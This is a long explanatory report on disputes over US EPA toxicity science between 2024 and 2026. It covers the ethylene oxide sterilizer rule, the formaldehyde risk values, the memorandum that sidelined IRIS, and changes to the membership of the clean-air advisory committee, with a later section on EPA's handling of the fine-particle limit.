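The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate toxic air pollutants in two stages. The agency first mandates the controls that the best plants already use. Within eight years, it must check whether the remaining risk is acceptable and tighten the standards if it is not. EPA did this check for sterilizers in 2006, using a cancer estimate from California, and found that the existing standards were good enough.

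The 2016 value was about 60 times higher than the one EPA had used in that check. EPA therefore did a second risk check, which it said the law allowed but did not require, and issued a new rule in April 2024. The largest plants would have to remove 99.99% of the gas from the air leaving their sterilization chambers. Most plants would have to measure emissions continuously, and many would have to enclose their work areas to keep the gas from escaping. EPA expected the industry's emissions to fall by 90% (Vargas, 2026, *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers*).

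Both sides sued in June 2024. An association of sterilizing companies challenged the rule, and so did environmental and community groups.

In July 2025, President Trump exempted a list of sterilizing plants for two years beyond the rule's deadlines. Kann (2025) reported in *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules* that the list included plants in Georgia. The exempted plants must still meet the older standards. The Clean Air Act lets a president grant such exemptions if the necessary technology is not available and national security requires the exemption, so no company had to argue that the gas was safer than EPA believed.

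In *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, a New York Times investigation, Lipton and Joselow (2026) counted 202 plants of various kinds that the president had exempted from clean-air rules. They found that the equipment was readily available and that companies had given little detail to support their national security claims. Aaron Szabo, the head of EPA's air office, helped handle the requests and had been a lobbyist for a trade association of medical device makers. If that account is right, the exemptions were poorly justified, but they did not change the scientists' estimate. They relieved the industry faster than six years of argument about the estimate had done.

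### A doubt of fivefold, not 2,000-fold

In March 2026, EPA proposed to repeal the risk-based parts of the 2024 rule, along with the requirements for continuous monitoring and enclosures. EPA (2026) gave two independent reasons.

The first is legal. EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as allowing only one risk check for each industry. The act requires the agency to review the available technology at least every eight years but mentions the risk check only once, with a deadline. EPA infers that Congress did not want the check repeated. In 2024 the agency argued that it could repeat the check because nothing in the act forbade it, and it applied that view to other rules too, including the one that required fence monitoring at the neoprene plant.

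Under the new reading, as Vargas points out, EPA could not repeat a completed risk check for any toxic air pollutant, even if scientists found the pollutant far more dangerous than they had thought. EPA could still tighten standards through its technology reviews, where it accepts higher costs for especially dangerous substances. But it would lose the most direct way to use a new toxicity value in a regulation.

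EPA's second reason is that the IRIS value is too uncertain to use. The agency relies on a technical memo it wrote in 2019 about two choices in the 2016 calculation. Another model that fitted the data well would have given a value as low as half the IRIS figure. Using the best estimate instead of the upper confidence limit would have given one as low as a third of it. According to the memo, the two changes together could reduce the value to as little as a fifth.

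Dividing the IRIS value by five gives a risk of one in 100,000 at 0.0055 ppb. The Texas figure of 2.4 ppb is still more than 400 times higher. The reduced value would be about 12 times the one EPA relied on in 2006, when it decided that no further controls were needed. Any plant whose estimated risk had been above 500 in a million would remain above EPA's usual limit of 100 in a million.

The figure of five covers only part of the uncertainty. It reflects two choices in one study and leaves out errors in the workers' estimated exposures. It also includes only reductions, although the 2016 assessment had found alternatives that would raise the lymphoid part. Even so, the uncertainty EPA cites is far too small to support the Texas value, and EPA has not proposed to adopt it. EPA asked the public for data and left open what it would use instead.

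The agency also argues that new evidence has appeared since the value was defended in court. In 2022 it found that the most relevant new publications only reanalysed studies it had already considered. In the 2026 proposal it concedes that it is "not entirely clear how many new studies" there have been, but says that any new information could plausibly change the assessment, which would be true of almost any toxicity value. In its announcement, EPA objected to an "almost decade old" estimate, yet the repeal would leave sterilizers under a 2006 risk check that used a value built on EPA work from 1985.

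The first reason is a legal argument about what the statute permits, not pressure on scientists. The second comes closer to such pressure. EPA knew about these uncertainties when it used the value in 2020, and it later defended the value in court. The reversal followed a change of government, and the new evidence for it is thin. But the agency published its reasoning and invited responses, so others can check its scientific claim, which was not possible with the presidential exemptions.

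EPA estimates that the proposed changes would add 7.8 tons of ethylene oxide a year to the air, compared with full compliance with the 2024 rule. It estimated companies' savings but not the effect on health, citing limits in its methods and data. The economic case for the repeal therefore does not use the toxicity value, though even a value five times lower would have implied some additional cancers to weigh against the savings.

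### Since the proposal

Opponents responded in May 2026. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) called the proposal "irretrievably flawed" on legal and public health grounds. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) argued that finalizing it would be unlawful and asked EPA to keep or strengthen the 2024 rule. In April, while the comment period was open, EPA had issued the memorandum that turned the agency away from IRIS altogether.

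That same month, a faulty valve at an exempted sterilizing plant near Richmond, Virginia, released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, according to Lipton and Joselow. The plant's state permit allows 400 pounds a year. The leak came from storage drums, and it is unclear whether the 2024 rule would have prevented it.

EPA had apparently not completed the repeal by early December 2026. The lawsuits over the 2024 rule have been on hold while the agency reconsiders it, so no court has yet ruled on whether EPA may check the same industry's risk twice.

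## Formaldehyde and the EPA's turn away from its central toxicity programme

The dispute over formaldehyde was mostly about whether EPA would ever finish a value for it, whereas opponents of the ethylene oxide value were fighting one that EPA had already published. Manufacturers use formaldehyde, a gas, to make wood glues, plastics, paints and many other products, and the United States makes or imports between 1 and 5 billion pounds of it a year. Trees, fires and the human body also produce it. Breathing enough of it irritates the eyes and nose, and years of exposure can cause cancer of the upper throat.

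### How IRIS acquired its reviews

EPA created IRIS in 1985 to make its offices more consistent in judging how toxic a chemical is. For the first decade, the offices that write the rules drafted the toxicity summaries, and agency workgroups agreed on them. In 1996 EPA moved the work to its research office and added outside peer review and public comment.

Complaints continued, according to Fotouhi, and in 2004 the White House budget office began coordinating a review of each assessment by other parts of the government, much as it does for regulations. Some of those reviewers, such as the Defense Department, faced large bills for cleaning up the chemicals being assessed. In 2009 EPA took over coordination and set out a 13-step process that it hoped would be faster.

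Each of these reforms answered a criticism, and several gave critics another chance to intervene. Outside review, government review and public comment probably reduce the number of mistakes a programme makes, but they also give anyone who prefers the old toxicity value more opportunities to keep it in place.

### Formaldehyde from 1989 to 2024

IRIS issued a cancer summary for formaldehyde in 1989. EPA derived the early unit risk, 1.3 in 100,000 per microgram per cubic metre, from nasal tumours in rats. It began work on a replacement in the late 1990s.

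In 2009, before EPA had released a draft of its formaldehyde assessment, Senator David Vitter of Louisiana blocked the nomination of the chemist Paul Anastas to run the agency's research office. Vitter wanted the National Academies to review the assessment. EPA agreed in December, and the Senate then confirmed Anastas.

In its June 2010 draft, EPA concluded that formaldehyde causes leukaemia and Hodgkin lymphoma as well as cancers of the nose and throat, which made the proposed unit risk several times higher than the old one. In April 2011 the Academies' committee accepted the evidence for cancers of the nose and upper throat, but found that EPA had not adequately supported its case on leukaemia. The committee also criticised how EPA had chosen and weighed studies, and added a chapter of advice for all IRIS assessments. Congress later told EPA to follow that advice.

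EPA staff had a new draft ready by late 2017. Scott Pruitt, then the agency's head, told senators in January 2018 that he understood it was complete, but EPA did not release it. In December 2018 the agency left formaldehyde off its list of IRIS priorities. Work resumed in 2021 under a new administration, and EPA published a draft in April 2022. A second Academies committee reported in 2023 that the draft followed the earlier advice and that the evidence supported its findings, though it asked for clearer documentation.

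IRIS published the final values in August 2024. The unit risk for cancer was 1.1 in 100,000, including an adjustment for childhood exposure, about 15% lower than the 35-year-old value it replaced. It covered only cancer of the upper throat. IRIS had concluded that formaldehyde also causes myeloid leukaemia but thought the data too weak for a reliable number. Including leukaemia could have raised the unit risk as much as fourfold, according to EPA's *Revised Draft Human Health Risk Assessment for Formaldehyde* (2025). IRIS also set a long-term limit of 7 micrograms per cubic metre for effects other than cancer, such as asthma and reduced lung function.

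The delays had different causes. Vitter applied pressure by using a nomination to force a review, but the review found real faults. The EPA spent most of the time between 2011 and 2017 correcting them and rebuilding the method that had produced them, although six years is a long time to rewrite one assessment.

The stall from late 2017 to 2021 is much harder to defend. The draft was due for outside review next, so withholding it prevented the scrutiny that critics had demanded in 2009. EPA said its offices had not named formaldehyde as a priority for IRIS, but a year later it made formaldehyde a high priority for evaluation under another law, which makes that explanation seem weak.

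### Irritation in place of cancer

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to decide whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk" without considering costs and, if it does, to write a rule that removes the risk. EPA's chemicals office completed its evaluation of formaldehyde in January 2025. It used the IRIS values for long-term exposure, found an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers, and reported "high confidence" in its overall conclusions.

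In December 2025 the same office proposed to drop both IRIS values. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) would replace them with a single level of 0.3 parts per million (ppm), based on irritation of the eyes and nose. EPA would apply this level to everyone and to every length of exposure, from 15 minutes to a lifetime.

The biological argument is that formaldehyde acts where it first touches the body. In this account, high concentrations kill cells in the nose, and repeated regrowth of the tissue eventually leads to tumours. Irritation starts at lower concentrations than cell damage, so preventing irritation would also prevent cancer. WHO and Health Canada have both used this reasoning.

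To judge a short exposure, EPA divides the harmless level found in studies by the level people breathe. It compares the result, called the margin of exposure, with a required minimum that allows for differences between people. The 2024 calculation used a harmless level of 0.5 ppm and a required margin of 3, while the proposal uses 0.3 ppm and a required margin of 1.

Take recycling workers. EPA's central estimate of their short-term exposure works out at about 0.216 ppm.

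- Old calculation: 0.5 ÷ 0.216 = 2.31, below the required 3, which indicates a risk.
- New calculation: 0.3 ÷ 0.216 = 1.38, above the required 1, which does not.

EPA lowered the concentration it considers harmless, but it reduced the required safety margin by more. The highest acceptable concentration therefore rises from 0.17 to 0.3 ppm, and the workers' exposure now falls below it. Recycling workers at the high end of the exposure estimates breathe about 0.59 ppm, which is still too high, but EPA lists recycling among five uses in which inhalation by workers would no longer contribute to the unreasonable risk.

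Dropping the cancer value has a larger effect. At 0.3 ppm over a 40-year working life, the IRIS unit risk for adults implies about 2.8 extra cancers per 10,000 workers, nearly three times the benchmark EPA had used. For someone who breathed 0.3 ppm continuously from birth, the risk would be about 4 in 1,000. Under the threshold theory, both risks are close to zero. The proposed level is also more than 50 times the IRIS long-term limit for asthma and other effects.

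The next table compares EPA's values with existing workplace limits, all in ppm.

| Source of the limit | Full shift | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EPA evaluation, January 2025 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| EPA proposal, December 2025 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Federal workplace research agency (advisory) | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| Association of industrial hygienists (advisory) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Federal workplace safety agency (binding) | 0.75 | 2 |

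EPA's values are not yet limits, and the agency can also consider cost and feasibility when it writes a rule. Even the relaxed value is well below the binding American workplace limit, which dates from 1992, and it matches the European Union's.

### What EPA's reviewers had advised

EPA (2025) said that the proposal carried out the recommendations of several peer-review bodies and therefore needed no further peer review. Two panels did give the proposal substantial support. The Human Studies Review Board, which advises EPA on research with human volunteers, preferred laboratory studies of irritation to surveys of people's homes and saw no need for an extra safety factor. The Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, which met in May 2024, reported that the IRIS unit risk "should not be used" and that most of the information presented favoured a threshold.

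But the chemicals committee had not reached agreement. EPA's marked-up revision still shows the text of the earlier evaluation, which quotes the committee as reporting that "several" members thought the unit risk was the most appropriate approach. The committee as a whole asked EPA to consider the best science and decide whether a threshold existed. It suggested a safety factor of either 1 or 3. Members had seen only the 2022 draft from IRIS, and many were uneasy about reviewing values that were not yet final.

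EPA also gives little weight to the Academies' favourable 2023 review because that committee did not do its own hazard assessment. The 2011 committee had not done one either, yet industry had long cited its criticism. The critics who wanted the Academies' judgment in 2009 do not seem to have felt bound by it when the 2023 review went against them.

EPA's summary of the evidence also contains a discrepancy. EPA writes in the text of the notice that none of the volunteer studies found effects from constant exposure at or below 0.5 ppm, but the accompanying table lists one in which volunteers felt discomfort at 0.24 ppm after the first two hours. That concentration is below the proposed level, and the timing suggests that the length of exposure matters. A fresh review might have caught the discrepancy.

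### California's objections and industry's case

In January 2026, California's health hazard office (OEHHA, 2026) objected to the proposal on three grounds. The office was not a detached observer, since its director, Kristina Thayer, had run the EPA division that housed IRIS.

The first objection is about cancer. Formaldehyde reacts directly with DNA, and California's scientists think it probably causes cancer through both mutations and repeated tissue damage. Preventing the damage would not necessarily prevent the mutations. EPA's cancer guidelines call for assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose, all the way to zero, when a chemical acts directly on DNA or when nobody has established how it causes tumours.

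OEHHA also considers irritation a poor guide to lasting harm. Volunteers report it themselves, and odour can influence their answers. IRIS had found effects on asthma and lung function at lower concentrations.

The third objection is that the proposed level includes no safety factor. One of the key studies tested 41 healthy adults aged 20 to 40. The researchers classed about half of them as hypersensitive, but based this on tests with carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. Another study found more nose and throat irritation among adults and children exposed to more than about 0.065 ppm. WHO, which EPA cites in favour of a threshold, used two of the same volunteer studies and applied a factor of five. Dividing EPA's earlier 0.5 ppm by five gives 0.1 ppm, a third of the proposed level.

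The American Chemistry Council's *EPA's TSCA Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* presents the industry's case. The council welcomes the threshold and the greater weight on controlled studies, in which researchers know what each volunteer breathed. People in homes and schools also encounter dust mites, mould and traffic fumes, so it is hard to attribute their asthma to formaldehyde. The council adds that harm depends on the concentration, not on how long exposure lasts, and it denies that formaldehyde causes leukaemia. It also cites 1.5 million jobs that formaldehyde technologies support, but the law bars EPA from considering jobs when it judges the risk.

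The threshold argument is serious science, and a majority of the chemicals committee found it persuasive. Removing every safety margin has much weaker support. EPA could have accepted a threshold for cancer and still kept a factor of three or five for sensitive people. The volunteer studies date from 1983 to 2013, so no new experiment explains why the agency changed its view within eleven months.

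### Who changed the value, and where the rule stands

EPA's Office of Chemical Safety and Pollution Prevention, which is also responsible for the formaldehyde rule, led the change. Its senior officials in 2025 included Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, who had both worked for the American Chemistry Council. The published documents attribute the change to the office rather than to individuals, so they do not show what either official contributed.

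Political direction began before 2025. According to EPA's notice, the previous leadership of the chemicals office told staff to use the IRIS values from January 2021, before they were final, and kept to that policy after the chemicals committee criticised the values. This is the present leadership's account of its predecessors, but it is consistent with the 2025 evaluation. In both periods, officials responsible for a rule decided which estimate their scientists would use.

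EPA justified the reversal partly with "Restoring Gold Standard Science", an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The order calls for federal science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review. It also discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they bear on the decision. Few scientists would dispute the first set of aims, but it is hard to decide what counts as overly precautionary, and the order puts senior appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. The formaldehyde proposal cites the order but did not go through a new peer review.

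EPA still maintains that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, partly because the findings on skin contact have not changed. The dispute is therefore over how strict the rule will be. Comments closed on 2 February 2026. A panel of federal officials must consult small businesses about the rule. EPA's page on the panel, *SBAR Panel*, lists 13 July 2026 as the convening date but gives no date for a proposed rule. Several wood-products companies are taking part as advisers, according to *EPA Changes Course on Formaldehyde Risk Analysis*, a notice from their trade association, AWC. The January 2025 evaluation stands unless EPA adopts the revision.

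### The memorandum of April 2026

Replacing two values for one chemical left the rest of IRIS intact. In February 2026 Chris Jahn, the head of the American Chemistry Council, told a conference that it was time to eliminate IRIS "once and for all" (Bloomberg Law's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026)). On 27 April Fotouhi sent the agency's offices a six-page memorandum that largely eliminated the programme. ProPublica, which obtained the memorandum, reported that EPA had reassigned most of the programme's scientists over the previous year.

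On the science, Fotouhi argues that IRIS stacks one cautious assumption on another. This is a real danger, because an assessor who overstates the risk threefold at each of four steps will end up 81 times too high, even if each step looks moderate. Fotouhi says the resulting "safe" levels can be far below what nature or the human body produces.

The memorandum illustrates the charge with one chemical, ethylene oxide. Critics have said that its IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the level naturally present in the body. But Fotouhi cites only the fivefold uncertainty that EPA had given in its sterilizer proposal, and correcting for that would leave nearly all of the gap.

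The charge that IRIS stacks one cautious assumption on another fits formaldehyde poorly. IRIS derived the cancer value from data on workers, and the animal data gave a similar result. It left leukaemia out of that value, and the adjustment for childhood exposure less than doubled the risk. The long-term limit for other effects included a single safety factor of three. IRIS may still have been too cautious in assuming that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls, but that is only one disputed assumption.

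Fotouhi then gave four instructions:

- The offices that write rules will produce their own toxicity values. A new science office will support them. It sits within the office of EPA's administrator, according to Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026), in *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment*, a law firm's guide for companies.
- The IRIS website will carry a disclaimer that its values cover only two of the four steps of a risk assessment and are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels".
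- EPA offices should review past decisions that relied on IRIS and consider whether to change them.
- States and other outside users should consider doing the same.

The disclaimer is accurate, since a toxicity value was never a regulation. But EPA and the states use IRIS values to plan the clean-up of contaminated land, set goals for drinking water and limit air pollution, and the memorandum does not supply replacements. Targ and colleagues expect companies negotiating permits or clean-ups to ask which values now apply.

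Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for the EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that anyone who wants to ignore a permit can now cite the memorandum. The EPA replied that nobody may ignore existing rules and that changing a permit or standard requires public participation. Both points can be true, because a company can comply with its current permit while citing the memorandum to argue for a weaker one.

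Before joining EPA, Fotouhi worked as a lawyer for companies accused of toxic pollution. His clients included Medline, which uses ethylene oxide. EPA said he had met all ethics obligations. His past work is a reason to check the arguments closely, but it does not show that they are wrong.

### Who should estimate a chemical's potency

Congress never authorised IRIS in a statute. Fotouhi treats this as a weakness, and in one sense it is, because no law specifies what question IRIS should answer. One law may cover workers and another children who drink from a well. A single value for all purposes depends on assumptions about whom to protect and with what margin of safety, and those assumptions may not suit a particular law. EPA's offices then lose time reconciling the IRIS value with their own rules. They could instead do complete assessments themselves, as the agency's pesticide office has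 long done.

The lack of a statute establishing IRIS also made the programme easier to restrict. In 2025 Republicans in Congress introduced bills to stop EPA from using IRIS values in rules and permits, but neither chamber voted on them. A deputy administrator then did much of what the bills proposed by issuing a memorandum.

ProPublica reported that EPA had deliberately kept IRIS apart from the offices that write rules, to protect its science from industry influence. The case against the change is that an office that writes a rule has to justify the rule's cost to the White House, companies and the courts, which gives it an incentive to adjust the science. If the same office also chooses the shape of the dose-response curve, it can change the estimate to make the rule easier to defend. An office eager to regulate could move the estimate in the opposite direction.

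Two offices could also assign the same chemical different potencies in air and in water. Different laws may justify different safety margins, but a chemical's toxicity does not depend on which law applies. The first decade of IRIS is only a partial precedent, because the rule-writing offices then needed agreement from workgroups across the agency.

EPA could meet most of Fotouhi's legal objection by having a central group publish the evidence and a range of dose-response estimates, then letting each office publicly choose its own margin of safety. The formaldehyde dispute shows why a separate estimate is useful. Outsiders can calculate the 2.8 cancers per 10,000 workers only because IRIS published a unit risk that the chemicals office later rejected. Chemicals that EPA assesses from now on may have no second estimate for comparison.

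The change also affects work that IRIS had already finished. EPA has not published the programme's report on PFNA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, although it was ready in April 2025. In August 2026, Mulkey reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency's estimates of local cancer risk from air pollution, which had used IRIS values, were missing. It is not clear that the memorandum was the cause.

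### Ten disputes among 500 assessments

IRIS holds more than 500 assessments. There is no standard count of the contested ones, and the number depends on the definition. If a contested assessment is one whose value companies or government agencies have publicly disputed for years, the best-known cases number about ten: formaldehyde, ethylene oxide, chloroprene, dioxin, arsenic, hexavalent chromium, perchlorate, naphthalene and the solvents trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene.

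That is 2% of the total. Even if the true number were five times as large, nine in ten assessments would have been unaffected. But these percentages understate the problem, because IRIS completed many of its assessments in the early years, often for chemicals of little commercial importance. It has finished only a few a year since the early 2000s, and serious disputes have been common over recent assessments of important chemicals.

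In most of the ten cases, an identifiable company, industry or agency expected a large bill. The Defense Department, for instance, faced clean-up costs for perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel. Usually a new toxicity value was likely to be much stricter than the old one, or regulators had begun to use an existing value in a new way. The science also left room for honest disagreement, most often about low doses. The amount of a chemical in use does not explain the disputes, because people fought over the values for both formaldehyde, which is everywhere, and chloroprene, which only one American plant made into neoprene.

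The memorandum makes it cheaper for companies to object to IRIS values. Until 2026, a company had to find fault with the particular value it disliked, which was worth the expense only when a great deal of money was at stake. Now it can start by citing EPA's own doubts about all IRIS values, even for a chemical whose value nobody had thought worth contesting.

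## Disputes over who sits on US advisory committees

EPA staff ran IRIS, so a memorandum was enough to turn the agency away from it. Much of the government's other scientific advice comes from outside experts who serve short terms on advisory committees. The official who receives the advice usually appoints these experts, and can replace them without disputing any of their numbers. Officials have repeatedly changed the membership of EPA's clean-air committee since 2017. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, cigarette companies sued to remove committee members.

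### How cost became an argument about evidence

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits for common air pollutants that protect public health with a margin of safety. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews the evidence and recommends changes at least every five years. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air agency. EPA makes the decision but must justify any important departure from the committee's advice, as the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) confirms.

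Courts have taken seriously EPA's duty to explain departures from CASAC's advice. In 2006 EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre although CASAC had advised 13 to 14, and three years later the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back for a better explanation. In 2013 the same court upheld an ozone limit looser than CASAC wanted, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its advice rested on science or on a view about how much safety is enough. A law firm's blog post, Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), calls agreement with CASAC "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for surviving in court. The ozone case suggests that agreement isn't necessary, but an administrator with a sympathetic committee has much less to explain.

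In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations" from the setting of national air quality standards. States can weigh costs when they decide how to meet a standard, and EPA can make allowances when it enforces one.

The bar on considering costs causes trouble mainly because scientists have not found a harmless concentration of fine particles. Any limit above zero therefore leaves some harm, and each further cut tends to cost more than the last. A company that thinks the next cut is too expensive gains nothing by telling EPA so, but it can argue that the evidence at low concentrations is too uncertain. Supporters of a stricter limit have a similar incentive to present it as a scientific conclusion, although no study can determine how much risk is acceptable.

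Before the Supreme Court ruled, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner had described this habit in "The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation" (1995). She used "science charade" to mean an agency presenting a policy choice as though it followed from the science. Wagner argued that agencies have a legal incentive to do this, because judges defer to technical expertise and a scientific finding is harder to challenge than a policy preference. The incentive already existed for air standards, since lower courts had barred regulators from considering costs when setting them since 1980.

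Evidence is thinner at low concentrations, so not every argument about uncertainty is a disguised argument about money. But the two arguments are often made together. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Kentucky and other states argue that uncertainty and cost both rise as limits fall, and that someone has to balance one against the other. Presidents have weighed costs too. In 2011 President Obama told EPA to shelve a stricter ozone limit, citing the burden of regulation during a weak recovery.

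### The specialists who met anyway

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across. They come from wildfires, dust, farming, engines and industry, and exposure is linked to heart attacks, asthma and early death. An EPA rule that took effect in 2013 cut the annual limit to 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

The committee's seven members cannot cover all the relevant fields, from atmospheric chemistry to statistics. Environmental Protection Network's *CASAC July 22 Meeting Comments* (2026) describes how larger panels of specialists on each pollutant worked alongside the committee for decades.

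In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of EPA, barred anyone receiving an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. A year later his acting successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the specialist panel on airborne particles that assisted the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. EPA wanted to finish its review of the particle standards by the end of 2020 and said the committee could do the work without the panel. In April 2019 the committee told Wheeler that it lacked some of the necessary expertise and asked him to restore the panel or appoint a similar one. EPA instead gave it a pool of consultants who answered questions in writing.

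Twenty of the dismissed specialists then met on their own near Washington in October 2019. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting. The specialists worked from the same EPA drafts as the official committee and recommended a limit between 8 and 10.

The official committee could not agree on whether to lower the limit. Its chair was Louis Anthony Cox, a risk consultant whose clients have included the American Petroleum Institute. Cox argued that studies linking particles to deaths do not establish that cleaner air would prevent those deaths. Members who wanted to keep the limit at 12 stressed this uncertainty. Those who wanted a lower limit pointed to harm in places where the air already met the standard. EPA kept the existing limit in December 2020.

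### From 12 to 9

Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of CASAC and of the agency's broader Science Advisory Board in March 2021. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* called the step unusual. Pruitt and Wheeler had reshaped the committees mainly by applying the grant rule and filling seats as terms ended. Regan said he was restoring scientific integrity after his predecessors had shut out qualified people.

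Cox sued, along with Stanley Young, a statistician Regan had removed from the Science Advisory Board. They argued that the new committees had no members from industry and so violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. In 2022 a federal judge refused to block the committees' work.

The new CASAC reviewed the particle limit with help from a new specialist panel and unanimously concluded that 12 was too high. The table lists each group's advice and members.

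| Group | Members | Advice on the annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| CASAC, 2019 | Consultant as chair; four of seven from state or local agencies | Divided between keeping 12 and lowering it |
| Dismissed specialists, 2019 | Twenty, mostly academics | 8 to 10 |
| CASAC, 2022 | Six academic researchers and one state official | All for lowering it; majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 |

In March 2024 EPA lowered the limit from 12 to 9. The D.C. Circuit's account of EPA's 2020 and 2024 decisions shows how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from a different way of reading it. Each major study reports the average concentration that its subjects breathed. In 2020 EPA averaged these figures across the American studies that used air monitors and got 13.5. Since the limit of 12 was already below that, EPA kept it. In 2024 EPA looked for the lowest average at which a key American study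 had found harm, found that it was 9.3, and set the limit just below it.

The study with the 9.3 average appeared after the cut-off date for the earlier review, so new evidence explains why the limit was set at 9 rather than slightly higher, but it does not explain the whole change. Some studies had already found harm in areas below 12, so a rule based on the lowest average would have supported a stricter limit in 2020 as well. Whether to base the limit on the average of the studies or the bottom of their range is a choice about safety margins. Both administrators described it mostly as a question of how far the studies could be relied on, as one would expect from Wagner's argument.

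Industry groups argued that EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. A limit applies at an area's most polluted monitor, and most residents breathe cleaner air. EPA had calculated that a limit 15% to 18% above a study's average, or 10.7 to 11 here, would generally keep typical exposure below the level in the study. The agency replied that it also wanted to protect people who live near the most polluted monitors. The court accepted this as a permissible judgment but did not find that it was the only permissible one.

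EPA could publish an economic analysis so long as it did not influence the limit. The agency estimated up to 4,500 fewer early deaths and $46 billion in net benefits in 2032, with up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of roughly $600 million. The benefit estimates opened the press release, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, so the analysis had a political role despite having no legal role.

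### Empty seats, a court ruling and a new committee

On 28 January 2025, eight days into President Trump's second term, members of both boards learned by email that the EPA was "resetting" them (Michigan Public, 2025). The EPA later said it had acted to reverse the boards' politicisation under Biden. CASAC then had no members for more than thirteen months.

Industry groups and about half the states had already sued over the limit of 9. EPA first told the court it planned to replace the limit with a new rule. In November 2025, with CASAC still empty, the agency instead asked the judges to strike the limit down. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this request as part of a wider effort to undo rules without the public notice and comment that a replacement requires. A ruling against the limit would also have spared EPA from explaining in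 a new rule why it was departing from unanimous scientific advice.

The court refused in June 2026. EPA and the challengers had argued that the agency must review all the evidence before any revision, even one made ahead of the five-year schedule. The judges found no such requirement in the act. They also rejected an attempt to get around *Whitman* by considering cost when deciding whether to revise a limit but not when choosing the number, an approach that would still let cost affect the result.

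A federal court in California has since given EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that violate the new limit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). States led by Kentucky have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, again raising the cost question.

Lee Zeldin, who heads EPA, had meanwhile filled the committee. Reilly (2025), in *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers*, counted 64 nominees for the seven seats. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists the choices, with Cox again in the chair:

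- two consultants, Cox and Young, who had both sued over the 2021 dismissals
- employees of Nucor, a steelmaker, and Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black
- officials from the environmental agencies of Indiana and Texas
- Brian Joondeph, an eye doctor in Colorado

Reilly and Guillén (2026) pointed out in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that none of the appointees is an academic researcher, although academics usually hold most of the seats and many were nominated. The state of Indiana and the Texas agency are among those asking the Supreme Court to review the limit of 9. Joondeph, who is also a political commentator, fills the physician's seat. Joselow (2026) reported that for 50 years the seat had gone to lung specialists, heart specialists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution.

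The appointments have defenders. *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*, from the National Association of Scholars, calls Cox and Young eminent. The association, which is unrelated to the National Academy of Sciences, acknowledges its ties to Cox and Young. Zeldin said that appointing two state officials would give states a stronger voice, which is reasonable because states have to carry out the standards.

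Zeldin did appoint academics to the new Science Advisory Board, where they hold 21 of the 37 seats, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). CASAC's advice carries more weight in court, which may be why he chose a different kind of member for it. The new CASAC held its first public meeting on 22 July 2026. Reilly and Guillén expected it to work first on lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides, so it may not advise on particles for some time.

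Judges defer to CASAC because they regard it as expert and independent. Foley Hoag's post raises the possibility that they will stop if each new president replaces the whole committee. CASAC's approval would then be less useful to either party when it controls the appointments.

### EPA stops putting a price on cleaner air

Cost-benefit analysis is allowed and often required for rules other than the national air standards, and fine particles dominate it. Avoided deaths from particles and ozone have made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for decades, according to Resources for the Future, an economics research institute. In January 2026, EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to these avoided deaths.

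The change came in a rule on turbines that burn fossil fuels at power plants. Utility Dive reported that an earlier version would have cost $166 million and produced net benefits of up to $340 million, partly through better health. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the final rule weakened existing requirements. EPA estimated the final rule's costs in dollars but left its health effects out of the calculation.

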